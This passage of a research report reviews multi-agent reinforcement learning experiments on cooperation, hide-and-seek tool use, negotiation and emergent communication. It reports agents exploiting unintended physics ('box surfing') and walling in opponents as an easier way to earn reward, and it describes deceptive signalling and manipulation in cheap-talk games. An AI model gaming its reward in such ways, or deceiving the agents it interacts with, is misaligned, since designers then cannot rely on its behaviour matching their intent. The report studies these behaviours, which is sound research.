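Here a is the agent's action, b is the partner's action, b̂ is the partner's predicted response to a, and α is the weight on the partner's estimated value. Morri and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. If α is 1 and only immediate payoffs count, cooperating is better for the agent whatever it expects the partner to do. If it expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2.

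The environment's reward is selfish, but this agent's objective is not, because the added term has the same effect as a prosocial reward. Cooperation between two such agents therefore isn't evidence that selfish agents will cooperate. Like other agents with prosocial rewards, the cooperative version is also easy to exploit. Against an ordinary agent trained with PPO, it earned 0.7 in the prisoner's dilemma while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

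Morri and colleagues therefore gave their agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

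This version is more relevant to the effect of incentives because the PPO agent facing it is selfish. The table shows the two players' combined reward in three repeated games. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other.

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with pre-trained switching agent | PPO with switching agent still learning |
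|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The PPO algorithm and the payoffs were the same throughout. The PPO agent learned to cooperate because its new partner made defection less rewarding than cooperation. This report counts that as a change in incentive, although the partner needed considerable capability to bring it about.

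Morri and colleagues also tested QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward, and it failed to reach the best outcome in any of the three games. As in Yasir and colleagues' stag hunt, removing the conflict of interest did not ensure cooperation.

### Beyond two actions and two players

The prisoner's dilemma suits reciprocity because each of an agent's two actions clearly counts as cooperation or defection, and its partner can respond in the next round. In a longer game, it may be hard to tell whether a partner is defecting, and retaliation may damage what both agents need.

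Two of the studies also used CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares, in which either agent can "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained with COALA-PG earned more in total than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. So learning-aware training can lead to cooperation when cooperating takes many steps.

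Morri and colleagues' switching agent was less successful there. Two PPO agents earned a combined reward of 14, a PPO agent and the switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent and the always-cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation over five runs, so the order is uncertain. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the always-cooperative one, and a partner frozen by a zap can't clean. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main problem is coordination rather than exploitation.

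All these experiments also involve only two players at a time, so it is clear who defected and any response reaches the right agent. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, an agent that defects to punish one player also harms the rest, and each player has little control over what the others do. Weis and colleagues present varied partners as a scalable route to cooperation, including for large pre-trained models, but they tested it only in the two-player, two-action game. In a group of five or more, adapting to the others might make an agent easier to extort without giving it enough influence to extort anyone in return. The mutual pressure that produced cooperation between two agents could then be missing.

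## Hide-and-seek: teamwork and tool use under team reward

Two-player games can't show whether a larger group will divide up a long task. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments put up to three agents on each team. Teammates received the same reward, and the two teams received opposite rewards. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how these agents learned to build shelters, climb ramps and eventually ride on boxes, although they were never directly rewarded for using objects.

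### The game and its reward

One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated physical world containing three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent of it, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and every agent's reward is zero. At each later step:

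- Each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are hidden, and −1 if a seeker sees any of them.
- Each seeker gets −1 if all the hiders are hidden, and +1 otherwise.

The only other reward term is a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area. The designers had reason to add it, because the play area in early builds was endless, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a summary on its website, describes hiders that picked up a box and kept running.

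A hider's reward depends on whichever member of its team is easiest to see. If one of two hiders is concealed and the other is in the open, both get −1, the same as if both were in the open. Under full team spirit in Dota 2, by contrast, each hero gained a little from any teammate's success.

The agents learned through self-play with PPO. By default they all ran copies of one network, each with its own observations and memory. During training, the part of the network that estimates future reward also received information about objects and agents that were out of sight. Identical weights might have made coordination easier, as in Dota 2, but agents that Baker and colleagues trained with separate weights went through the same six stages, only more slowly.

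### Six stages

| Episodes so far | Team | New behaviour | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run | – |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | Chasing no longer brings the hiders into view |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and climb in | A shelter alone no longer protects the hiders |
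| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | The seekers have no ramp near the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter | Locking the ramps is no longer enough |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter | The seekers have nothing to ride |

Riding a box, or "box surfing", works because the simulation lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it is not on the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grips it, the force moves the box too. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

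Competition between the teams explains why the learning continued for so long. Locking a ramp takes up preparation time and earns nothing while the seekers ignore ramps. Once seekers start climbing into shelters, locking ramps becomes one of the most useful things a hider can do. If the hiders then stay inside a closed shelter, each seeker loses a point at each of the 144 steps after preparation. A seeker that gets in by accident turns −1 into +1 for as long as it stays there, and training reinforces whatever it did.

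Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum because competition between the agents produces new tasks, so no designer has to write them. If hiders trained only against seekers that could not use ramps, they would have little left to learn after building their first good shelter.

Incentive is harder to separate from capability here because an agent's incentives depend partly on how its co-players behave. That behaviour kept changing, even though the reward formula stayed the same for hundreds of millions of episodes. Late hiders lock more objects than early ones partly because they are more skilled and partly because they face seekers that can use those objects. Training new hiders against frozen seekers from each stage could help separate the two causes, since the opponents would stay constant while the hiders improved.

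The researchers compared hide-and-seek with count-based exploration, which gave agents in the same kind of world a bonus for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved objects around without any obvious direction, and their use of the objects became less interesting as the count included more details of the world. An agent that can move boxes therefore won't necessarily learn to build shelters. However, the comparison removed both the original reward and the contest with the other team, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

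### What teammates added

Hiders with teammates divided the preparation by handling different objects. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

These increases are modest. If a lone hider locks four boxes, a team of two locks five and a team of three about five and a half, so each member of a larger team locks fewer boxes than the lone hider. This might be a sensible division of labour, since a good shelter needs only so many boxes, or the hiders might sometimes have got in each other's way. Two hiders that ignored each other could also lock more boxes than one, so a stronger test of coordination would be to replace one hider with an agent from a separate training run and measure how much worse the shelters became.

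In one variation, Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker, and all six stages still appeared. Competition with a single opponent is therefore enough for agents to learn the escalating use of tools, the experiment's most famous result. Teammates can share the work, but the agents don't need them to learn it.

### Scale, variety and what the agents could do elsewhere

Each network update used a batch of ten-step stretches of play, with 64,000 stretches in the standard batch. Larger batches greatly reduced training time, but the number of episodes needed to reach the fourth stage changed little for batches of at least 32,000. According to the paper, training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI states more exactly that these runs didn't reach the fourth stage within their allotted episodes, so longer runs might have reached it.

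Under the same reward formula, the amount of experience used for each update affected whether hiders learned to lock the ramps. This is evidence that capability matters for tool use, but it is much weaker evidence about cooperation, because the researchers measured progress by the stage reached, and a lone hider can reach every stage.

Fewer stages also appeared when the designers randomised less of the world. With less variation, an agent may be able to memorise one good layout instead of learning something general about boxes and ramps. But a simpler world may also lack the objects needed for later stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a version with one room, one box, one ramp, two hiders and a seeker, and counts four stages. The hiders lock the only box in the doorway, so the seeker has no box to surf on.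 *AutoDIME* (2022) also reports four stages in a one-room version with two agents on each side and more than one box. A separate "teacher" program chose where the boxes and the ramp started, and the published progression comes from a single run.

The skills were quite narrow. OpenAI moved trained hide-and-seek agents to other tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with agents trained with count-based exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did only slightly better on many of the tasks. They could position objects precisely enough to build a shelter during a game, but they couldn't use that skill in another setting without a lot more training. OpenAI suspects that the network had learned its skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt.

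### Protecting food by walling in the seekers

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues describe versions of the game with food. In one, the reward depended only on protecting the food. During the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, the hiders worked together to push them into a corner and wall them in. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead.

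This was probably less work than building the fort, because a corner already supplies part of the enclosure and a few motionless seekers take up less space than the area around the food. The reward was the same for shutting in the food or the seekers, so training favored the easier solution.

To wall in the seekers in the food version, the hiders needed much the same abilities as for building an ordinary shelter. They had to work together to move and lock heavy objects before time ran out. Because the same teamwork can serve to imprison the other team, shelter-building alone does not show that the hiders had learned to protect one another. Whether the behavior counts as cooperation also depends on which group one considers, since walling in the seekers raises the hiders' joint return and lowers the seekers'. In the standard game with equal teams, all the agents' rewards add up to zero at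 every step, so teamwork cannot raise the joint return of everyone.

### Repeating the experiment

The best replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a system for training agents on thousands of processors at once. They used the same environment, network and learning settings as the original and reached ramp locking up to five times faster. The other publicly available systems they tried couldn't handle the necessary batches of at least 320,000 steps. The replication covers the first four stages but not box surfing. It is also not fully independent, since Yi Wu is an author of both papers.

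Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the episode, so the hiders had to search more ground for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. They again measured how soon the agents learned to lock the ramps, with a shared reward throughout. With the same computing resources, learning to do so took almost twice as long. Doubling the resources halved the training time in one configuration of their system and made little difference in the other.

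Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, report a much looser replication with flying agents. They rewarded the hiders directly for closing doors and windows, so their hiders' "fort building" doesn't show that agents will discover shelters without such a reward. Their claimed speed-up is also misleading, because they compare their 2.3 million training steps with the original's 25 million episodes, each of which is 240 steps long.

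In *AgentGarten* (2026), a recent version of hide-and-seek, human data gave the players a different starting point. They were pretrained foundation models that wrote notes for their successors after each round of five games. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round, and seekers used ramps by the tenth. The report warns against treating these numbers as a direct comparison of efficiency, because the models already had abstract knowledge of objects and tools from pretraining. The games also did not test teamwork, since each had only one hider and one seeker.

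### The missing comparison

Baker and colleagues varied the scale of training, the world and the game, but they report no run in which teammates had separate rewards. The closest case is the game with one agent on each side, which has no teammates. The hiders' cooperation is consistent with results from Pong and Dota 2, where other researchers varied reward sharing, but this experiment doesn't show that the team reward caused it.

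It isn't obvious what individual rewards would do. Suppose each of two hiders got +1 when it was itself hidden and −1 when a seeker saw it:

| Hiders in view | Team reward, each hider | Individual reward, first hider | Individual reward, second hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only the second | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Team and individual rewards differ only when one hider is in view and the other is not. Under individual rewards, a hider inside a shelter would lose nothing by leaving its teammate outside. But one shelter can conceal both, and two hiders can build it faster, so individually rewarded hiders might still work together whenever there was time and room. They would be more likely to stop cooperating when boxes were scarce or one hider was late getting back. Comparing the two reward rules in an experiment would show how much of the teamwork depends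 on the shared reward and how much on the usefulness of a shared shelter.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, later used other games and varied how much reward agents shared from one episode to the next. In the two-player version, an agent's reward was a weighted average of its own payoff and its partner's. The weights were drawn at random, and in some episodes the two shared nothing. Each agent saw only a noisy reading of the weights. Baker then tested the trained agents with no sharing and no noise, so each played only for its own payoff.

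The test game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with every payoff double that in Weis and colleagues' version. Agents trained without sharing defected. Those trained with random sharing cooperated with one another and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

Baker also tried "hard" teams, whose members share rewards almost equally, as the teams in hide-and-seek do. Agents trained in hard teams never learned to reciprocate when they could see the weights exactly, probably for the same reason as Weis and colleagues' agents when a label identified their partner. An agent that already knows how to treat its partner doesn't have to watch what the partner does. Noise in the observed weights made the partner's behaviour a useful source of information, and reciprocity appeared sooner with more noise.

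In a version with three agents, two played at a time while the third watched. The trained agents usually defected more against an agent they had seen always defect than against one they had seen always cooperate, even though they had never played against either. Agents in hide-and-seek have no comparable reason to judge their teammates, because teams stay fixed throughout an episode and teammates always receive the same reward. A hider therefore never gains by refusing to help a teammate that failed to help it.

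## Negotiation games: when agents learn to communicate

The hiders in OpenAI's experiments shared one reward, so none of them had a reason to mislead a teammate. Agents bargaining over goods do have a reason to mislead each other, so one may exaggerate how much it wants something, and the other may then learn to ignore its messages. Negotiation games therefore test how far agents' interests have to overlap before they learn to communicate. The messages are usually cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly affect rewards, they bind no one and they can't be verified.

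### Why conflicting interests limit what agents can say

Garrido-Merchán begins with an example in which two agents have the same interests. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely, and a receiver must choose the matching action. Both get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the receiver can only guess, and each earns 0.5 on average. If the sender uses one symbol for A and another for B, and the receiver acts accordingly, each earns 1.

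This is an equilibrium, but so is "babbling", in which the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, because the receiver ignores whatever the sender picks and random symbols carry no information. Agents that begin with random behaviour are already babbling, so an unused channel is not enough to show that their interests conflict.

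The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens when interests conflict. In Garrido-Merchán's version, the sender sees a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)² and the sender's is (y − θ − b)², so the receiver wants y to equal θ, while the sender wants it to be higher by b, the bias.

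Exact reports can't last. Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever number it gets. A sender that sees 0.5 then does best to report 0.6. Once the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender does best to report 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer report can be stable. If the sender reports "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, the receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the sender's preferred action is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It prefers to report "low" when θ is smaller and "high" when θ is larger, so it never gains by lying.

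The number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1, where b is the bias. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only babbling. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a hard limit that no network architecture can exceed. The limit holds for equilibria of this game, in which one agent sends a single message. The exact numbers don't carry over to a negotiation in which both agents have private information and exchange several messages, and agents that are still learning may not be in equilibrium.

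### Dividing peppers, cherries and strawberries

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. At the start of each game, each agent receives private values for the three types of item, from 0 to 10 per unit. The agents take turns proposing which items to keep, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, or one accepts a proposal that asks for more items than the pool contains, both get nothing.

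The limit on turns varies at random between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of 10, the agent that moves first could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, and its partner would have to accept it or get nothing.

The agents communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent what the other has proposed, and a proposal is binding because the partner can accept it. The symbol channel carries strings of arbitrary symbols and is cheap talk. When the experimenters close a channel, the partner receives a fixed dummy symbol instead. If the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals, but the partner can only accept them unseen.

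Because the symbols are discrete, the two agents remain separate learners. If they exchanged continuous values instead, training errors could pass from the listener's network back into the speaker's, in effect making them one large network (Lazaridou and Baroni, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, 2020).

Cao and colleagues rewarded selfish agents for the value of their own items, and prosocial agents for the combined value of both agents' items. They scored each pair by its share of the best possible joint reward, which requires every item to go to the agent that values it more. In one game between selfish agents, the pool was five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 each, and the second at 8, 3 and 2, so the best joint reward was 40 + 35 + 2 = 77. In its last proposal, the second agent asked for four peppers and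 a cherry. That division would give it 35 and the first agent 37, for a total of 72, or about 94 per cent of the best joint reward.

The table shows the results over 20 random seeds, with 128 games for each.

| Open channels | Selfish, average | Selfish, middle half of results | Prosocial, average | Prosocial, middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.62–0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93–1.00 |
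| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88–1.00 |

The symbol channel didn't help selfish agents. They mostly repeated one symbol, and the two agents randomly alternated in taking the whole pool. Prosocial agents came close to the best possible division, and Cao and colleagues took this contrast as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge.

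However, prosocial agents also did well in silence, so the channel added only about four percentage points. A calculation with a single item shows how silent agents can score this well. If each agent's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, giving the item to whichever agent values it more yields 6.82 on average. Always giving it to the same agent yields 5, or 73 per cent of that maximum. If one agent keeps the item only when its own value is above 5, and otherwise leaves it to its partner, the average is 6.36, or 93 per cent. These two percentages are close to the scores of the silent selfish and silent prosocial pairs, respectively.

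The four-point gain is still most of what communication could have added, because agents without messages were only five points short of the maximum. Cao and colleagues also checked what the messages contained by training a separate classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from them. For prosocial pairs, it was right about the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline without the messages. It was right about the first agent's values 26 per cent of the time, little better than the baseline. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules did not assign these roles. For selfish pairs, the figures were only 25 and 21 per cent.

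The prosocial agents learned to use the channel with the same kind of network, so the selfish agents' failure to communicate wasn't due to a network that was too small. A conflict of interest could still have made a shared code harder to discover by trial and error.

Selfish agents negotiated when they could see each other's proposals. With proposals alone, the middle half of their results lay between 0.81 and 0.95, the same as when they could also exchange strings of symbols. Each agent gave up part of what it first asked for and still got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. An agent that misrepresents its wishes in a binding proposal risks having its partner accept and being left with items it doesn't value, whereas it can send a false string of symbols without that risk.

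Proposals were less useful for prosocial agents. Pairs with only the proposal channel scored 0.93, slightly below pairs that could not communicate, and adding proposals to the symbol channel lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.92. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents settled for proposals, which had a meaning from the start, and never developed meanings for the symbols. The agents had exactly the same interests, so the difficulty was in learning.

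In another experiment, one agent negotiated with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. A selfish agent that moved first and could see proposals got 81 per cent of its maximum reward from the one prosocial member. This rose to 96 per cent when every agent carried a name tag, so identifying the prosocial partner made that partner easier to exploit.

A prosocial agent developed a useful code with its community in only one version of the experiment, with five prosocial members and no name tags. Cao and colleagues suggest that tags let agents tell partners apart without attending to their messages. The labels in Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma may have prevented reciprocity in a similar way.

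### When interests partly overlap

Cao's agents were either fully selfish or fully prosocial. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) varied the degree of conflict between agents in a sender-receiver game. Agents trained with standard algorithms learned to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted, but they communicated less as the conflict grew.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed angle apart, and only the sender observes where the targets are. Each agent's loss is the angle between the receiver's action and its own target. If the receiver gets no information, its action is on average 90° from the sender's target. If the receiver learns where both targets are, it hits its own, and the sender's loss equals the angle between them. Revealing the targets therefore lowers the sender's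 average loss, compared with revealing nothing, only when that angle is below 90°.

A sender may also change the receiver's behaviour in a way that leaves the receiver worse off. Noukhovitch and colleagues treat this as manipulation rather than communication. The distinction isn't needed when agents share a reward, because a message then can't help one at the expense of the other.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also went back to Cao's negotiation game and found that, with a slight modification, selfish agents did learn to communicate. They conclude that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it.

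This shows that selfish agents can learn to communicate, but it only refines the claim that cooperation is a prerequisite. Agents don't need to share a reward, but each has to gain something when the other is better informed. This condition fits Crawford and Sobel's theorem better than Cao and colleagues' summary of the theorem does. They write that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but in the example above, a bias of 0.1 still allows two messages.

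There is much less evidence about agents whose interests are completely opposed. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found only one study in which agents competed for rewards without any common goal. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang et al., 2020) reports that competition made a code emerge faster, but the competition was between teams, so the agents that had to understand each other were on the same side. The teams also competed for performance rather than for a fixed stock of rewards.

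### Promising to cooperate

In a prisoner's dilemma, players have an incentive to falsely promise cooperation. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulate a population in which players can send a cooperative signal or stay silent before they act. A conditional cooperator sends the signal and cooperates with any partner that also sends it. A deceiver sends the same signal and then defects, so it exploits any conditional cooperator it meets.

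This model simulates evolution, not reinforcement learning. Its 2,500 players usually copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and occasionally adopt one of the eight possible strategies at random. When each player had about four neighbours, cooperation survived, and it was most common when about one update in a thousand was random. When any player could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without random updates and rose only slightly with them. Evidently the signal was not enough by itself, and cooperators also needed to form clusters where they mostly met one another.

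The model also applies a reasoning penalty to every strategy except two: signalling and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting. Deceivers incur this penalty, which may help honest signals survive.

More exploration destroyed cooperation in Weng and Lee's lattice, where all the agents shared a network. Each of Song's players has its own strategy, so a random change spreads only if others copy it.

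### Rewarding agents for being influential

Another way to get a channel into use is to reward the speaker when the listener responds. Jaques and colleagues did this in Cleanup and Harvest, where agents have mixed motives and each earns task reward only for itself. At every step, each agent sends one symbol, which all the others see at the next step. One part of an agent's network chooses its movements and learns only from the task reward. Another part chooses the symbol, and its reward is

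r = αe + βc

Here e is the agent's task reward, c is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. To calculate the influence of a message m on a listener j, the experimenters compare the listener's action probabilities after m with its average probabilities over all the messages the speaker might have sent:

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here, aⱼ is the listener's action, sⱼ is its observation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a listener goes to the river with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after another, and the speaker is equally likely to send either. The average probability is 0.5, so each symbol earns an influence reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the influence reward is 0.

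Agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned more collective reward for most of training than agents whose messages were trained on task reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the part of the network that chose symbols received no task reward. These results come from the best settings found, with five random seeds each.

The influence reward ignores how well the listener does, so it isn't prosocial. Jaques and colleagues argue that it should still favour useful messages, because the listener learns its movements from its own task reward and can ignore a speaker. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This doesn't prove that the messages raised earnings, because settings that help agents learn to collect apples might also help them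 learn to use messages.

A message that is useful on average can still mislead sometimes. The agents in these games meet repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this protection may be missing when agents meet only once. Cao and colleagues suspected that their selfish agents failed to communicate partly because they had no memory of earlier games and couldn't punish a lie.

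Garrido-Merchán points out that babbling remains an equilibrium even with the influence reward. If the listener ignores everything, every symbol earns the speaker an influence reward of 0, so the speaker has no reason to prefer an informative one. The reward helps once the listener starts to respond a little, because the speaker then earns more by making its symbols more informative.

An agent can also communicate without a message channel. In an earlier experiment in the same study, Jaques and colleagues rewarded one agent in Cleanup for influencing the others through its movements. It learned to move only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their view.

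### Messages that nobody uses

A message may contain information and still have no effect on the listener. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signalling", in which messages depend on what the speaker sees or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change the listener's behaviour. Communication requires both, but most of the measures reviewed in the paper capture only signalling.

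Their experiment used two selfish agents with partly conflicting interests. In each round, the agents saw new random payoffs, exchanged messages and chose their actions. One agent learned to signal what it was about to do, which looked like successful communication. Lowe and colleagues then changed the set-up in several ways and measured "speaker consistency", which is higher when an agent's messages reveal more about its next action. The table gives the results for games with two actions.

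| Version | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Partner receives the real messages | 0.202 |
| Partner receives random messages instead | 0.198 |
| Message part of the network is not trained | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

Messages predicted the speaker's next action almost as well when the partner never received them, so this link can't have developed because it was useful. It arose because messages and actions came from the same internal layers, which had learned to separate situations according to the best action. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to vary with the action. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the link almost disappeared.

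Lowe and colleagues tested directly whether agents listened to each other by changing a message and checking whether the partner's action probabilities changed. The message made almost no difference in 89 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight. The partner had little use for the messages because both agents could see the full payoff table and could predict each other's actions from it about as well without them. The same pattern appeared when the agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds, so repetition doesn't automatically make messages useful.

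Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test, since a network may perform worse simply because its inputs no longer look like those it was trained on. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward as evidence of communication if it comes from adding a channel to the same algorithm, but Lazaridou and Baroni warn that the channel's extra network capacity can also help agents learn. Cao's design reduces this capacity problem because agents with a closed channel kept the same network and received dummy symbols.

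The classifier in Cao's experiment measured only signalling. Evidence that prosocial agents also listened comes from the rise from 0.95 to 0.99 and from individual games in which the first agent changed its hidden proposal after receiving a message. A direct test would replace the second agent's message with one from another game and check whether the first agent's next proposal changed to match.

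## Signalling games, Hanabi and Diplomacy: when conventions make sense to people

Agents whose interests coincide have good reason to communicate, but their reward doesn't require anyone else to understand them. Two agents can therefore develop a code that works perfectly between them but is useless to a third. Such a code is a convention. A convention is legible if a person, or an agent from another training run, can follow it without having trained with the agents that use it.

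### Two objects and two symbols

Garrido-Merchán's matching game, in which a sender and a receiver both earn 1 for a match, is a simple Lewis signalling game. The philosopher David Lewis described such games in *Convention* (1969). For example, the sender might see a circle or a square and send the letter C or S, and the receiver then has to pick the shape.

| | Listener takes C for circle, S for square | Listener takes C for square, S for circle |
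|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses C for circle, S for square | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker uses C for square, S for circle | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows English would expect C to mean the circle. To agents trained from scratch, the letters are only two distinct inputs, and both codes earn the full reward every time. If a pair favours one code by chance early in training, the rewards reinforce it, and after that neither agent gains by switching alone. More capable agents would have no better basis for choosing, because the game contains no information about English spelling.

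Agents from different pairs often misunderstand each other. If each pair is equally likely to have learned either code, a speaker and a listener from different pairs succeed half the time, which is no better than guessing. With n objects and n symbols, there are n! perfect codes, or more than 3.6 million for ten objects. Two codes picked at random agree on one object on average, however large n is.

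### Codes that solve the task without being compositional

A code for many objects can also be compositional, meaning that its parts keep their meanings in new combinations. This makes the code easier to learn. For example, people can describe a dotted green square they have never seen by combining the words "dotted", "green" and "square".

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) looks for the conditions under which agents develop such a code. Its world has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answerer sees an object, and the questioner is told which two of its attributes to name, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and gets one back. It then names the two attributes. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and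 −10 otherwise. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects and were tested on the rest.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, as in a codebook, so new objects had no entry.

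The agents in the second version did not develop a human-like vocabulary, even though they had one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value. The questioner conveyed its whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols jointly to pick out one of 16 combinations, so the second answer meant nothing without the first. Twelve symbols used twice also allow 144 different replies, which is still enough to give each of the 64 objects its own name.

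Only the third version led to a compositional code. The questioning agent used one symbol to ask about shape, another for colour and a third for style, and a given answer to the colour question always meant the same colour.

A short calculation suggests why these restrictions worked. Two answers drawn from four symbols allow 16 replies, exactly as many as there are combinations of two attributes, so the replies can't carry any other information. If the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task and has only three to choose from, each question has to serve two tasks. When one question serves both the colour-and-shape task and the style-and-shape task, its answer can't depend on style in the first or on colour in the second, so it has to depend on shape alone.

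The reward was the same in all three versions. Kottur and colleagues changed the rules by cutting the vocabulary and reduced the answerer's capability by removing its memory. The code was more legible when the answerer was less capable, but they made both changes at once in the last version, so their separate effects are unknown. The test was also small, with about 13 new objects and six tasks for each, or 78 cases, so the first two versions differ by ten correct answers.

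A person would need a dictionary to read even the compositional code. There are 6 ways to assign three question symbols to three attributes and 24 ways to assign four answers to the values of each attribute, which makes 6 × 24³ = 82,944 compositional codes that all earn the same reward.

### Long messages for common things

Human languages tend to give common things short names. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether agents would do the same in a Lewis game with 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often. The speaker's messages could be up to 30 symbols long, using an alphabet of 40 that included an end-of-message symbol. Two symbols before the end marker would be enough to give every input its own name, since the other 39 symbols form 1,521 ordered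 pairs.

The successful pairs identified more than 99 per cent of the inputs, but their messages were almost the maximum length, and they used the longest ones for the most common inputs. The table compares average message lengths, weighted by how often each item occurs.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English, 1,000 most common words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
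| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained speakers' messages showed no bias towards length and resembled random typing. But untrained listeners produced more distinct internal responses to the long messages that trained speakers had developed than to shorter codes or human words. Long messages were easier to tell apart and carried no penalty for the speaker, whereas a person has to make an effort to say a long word.

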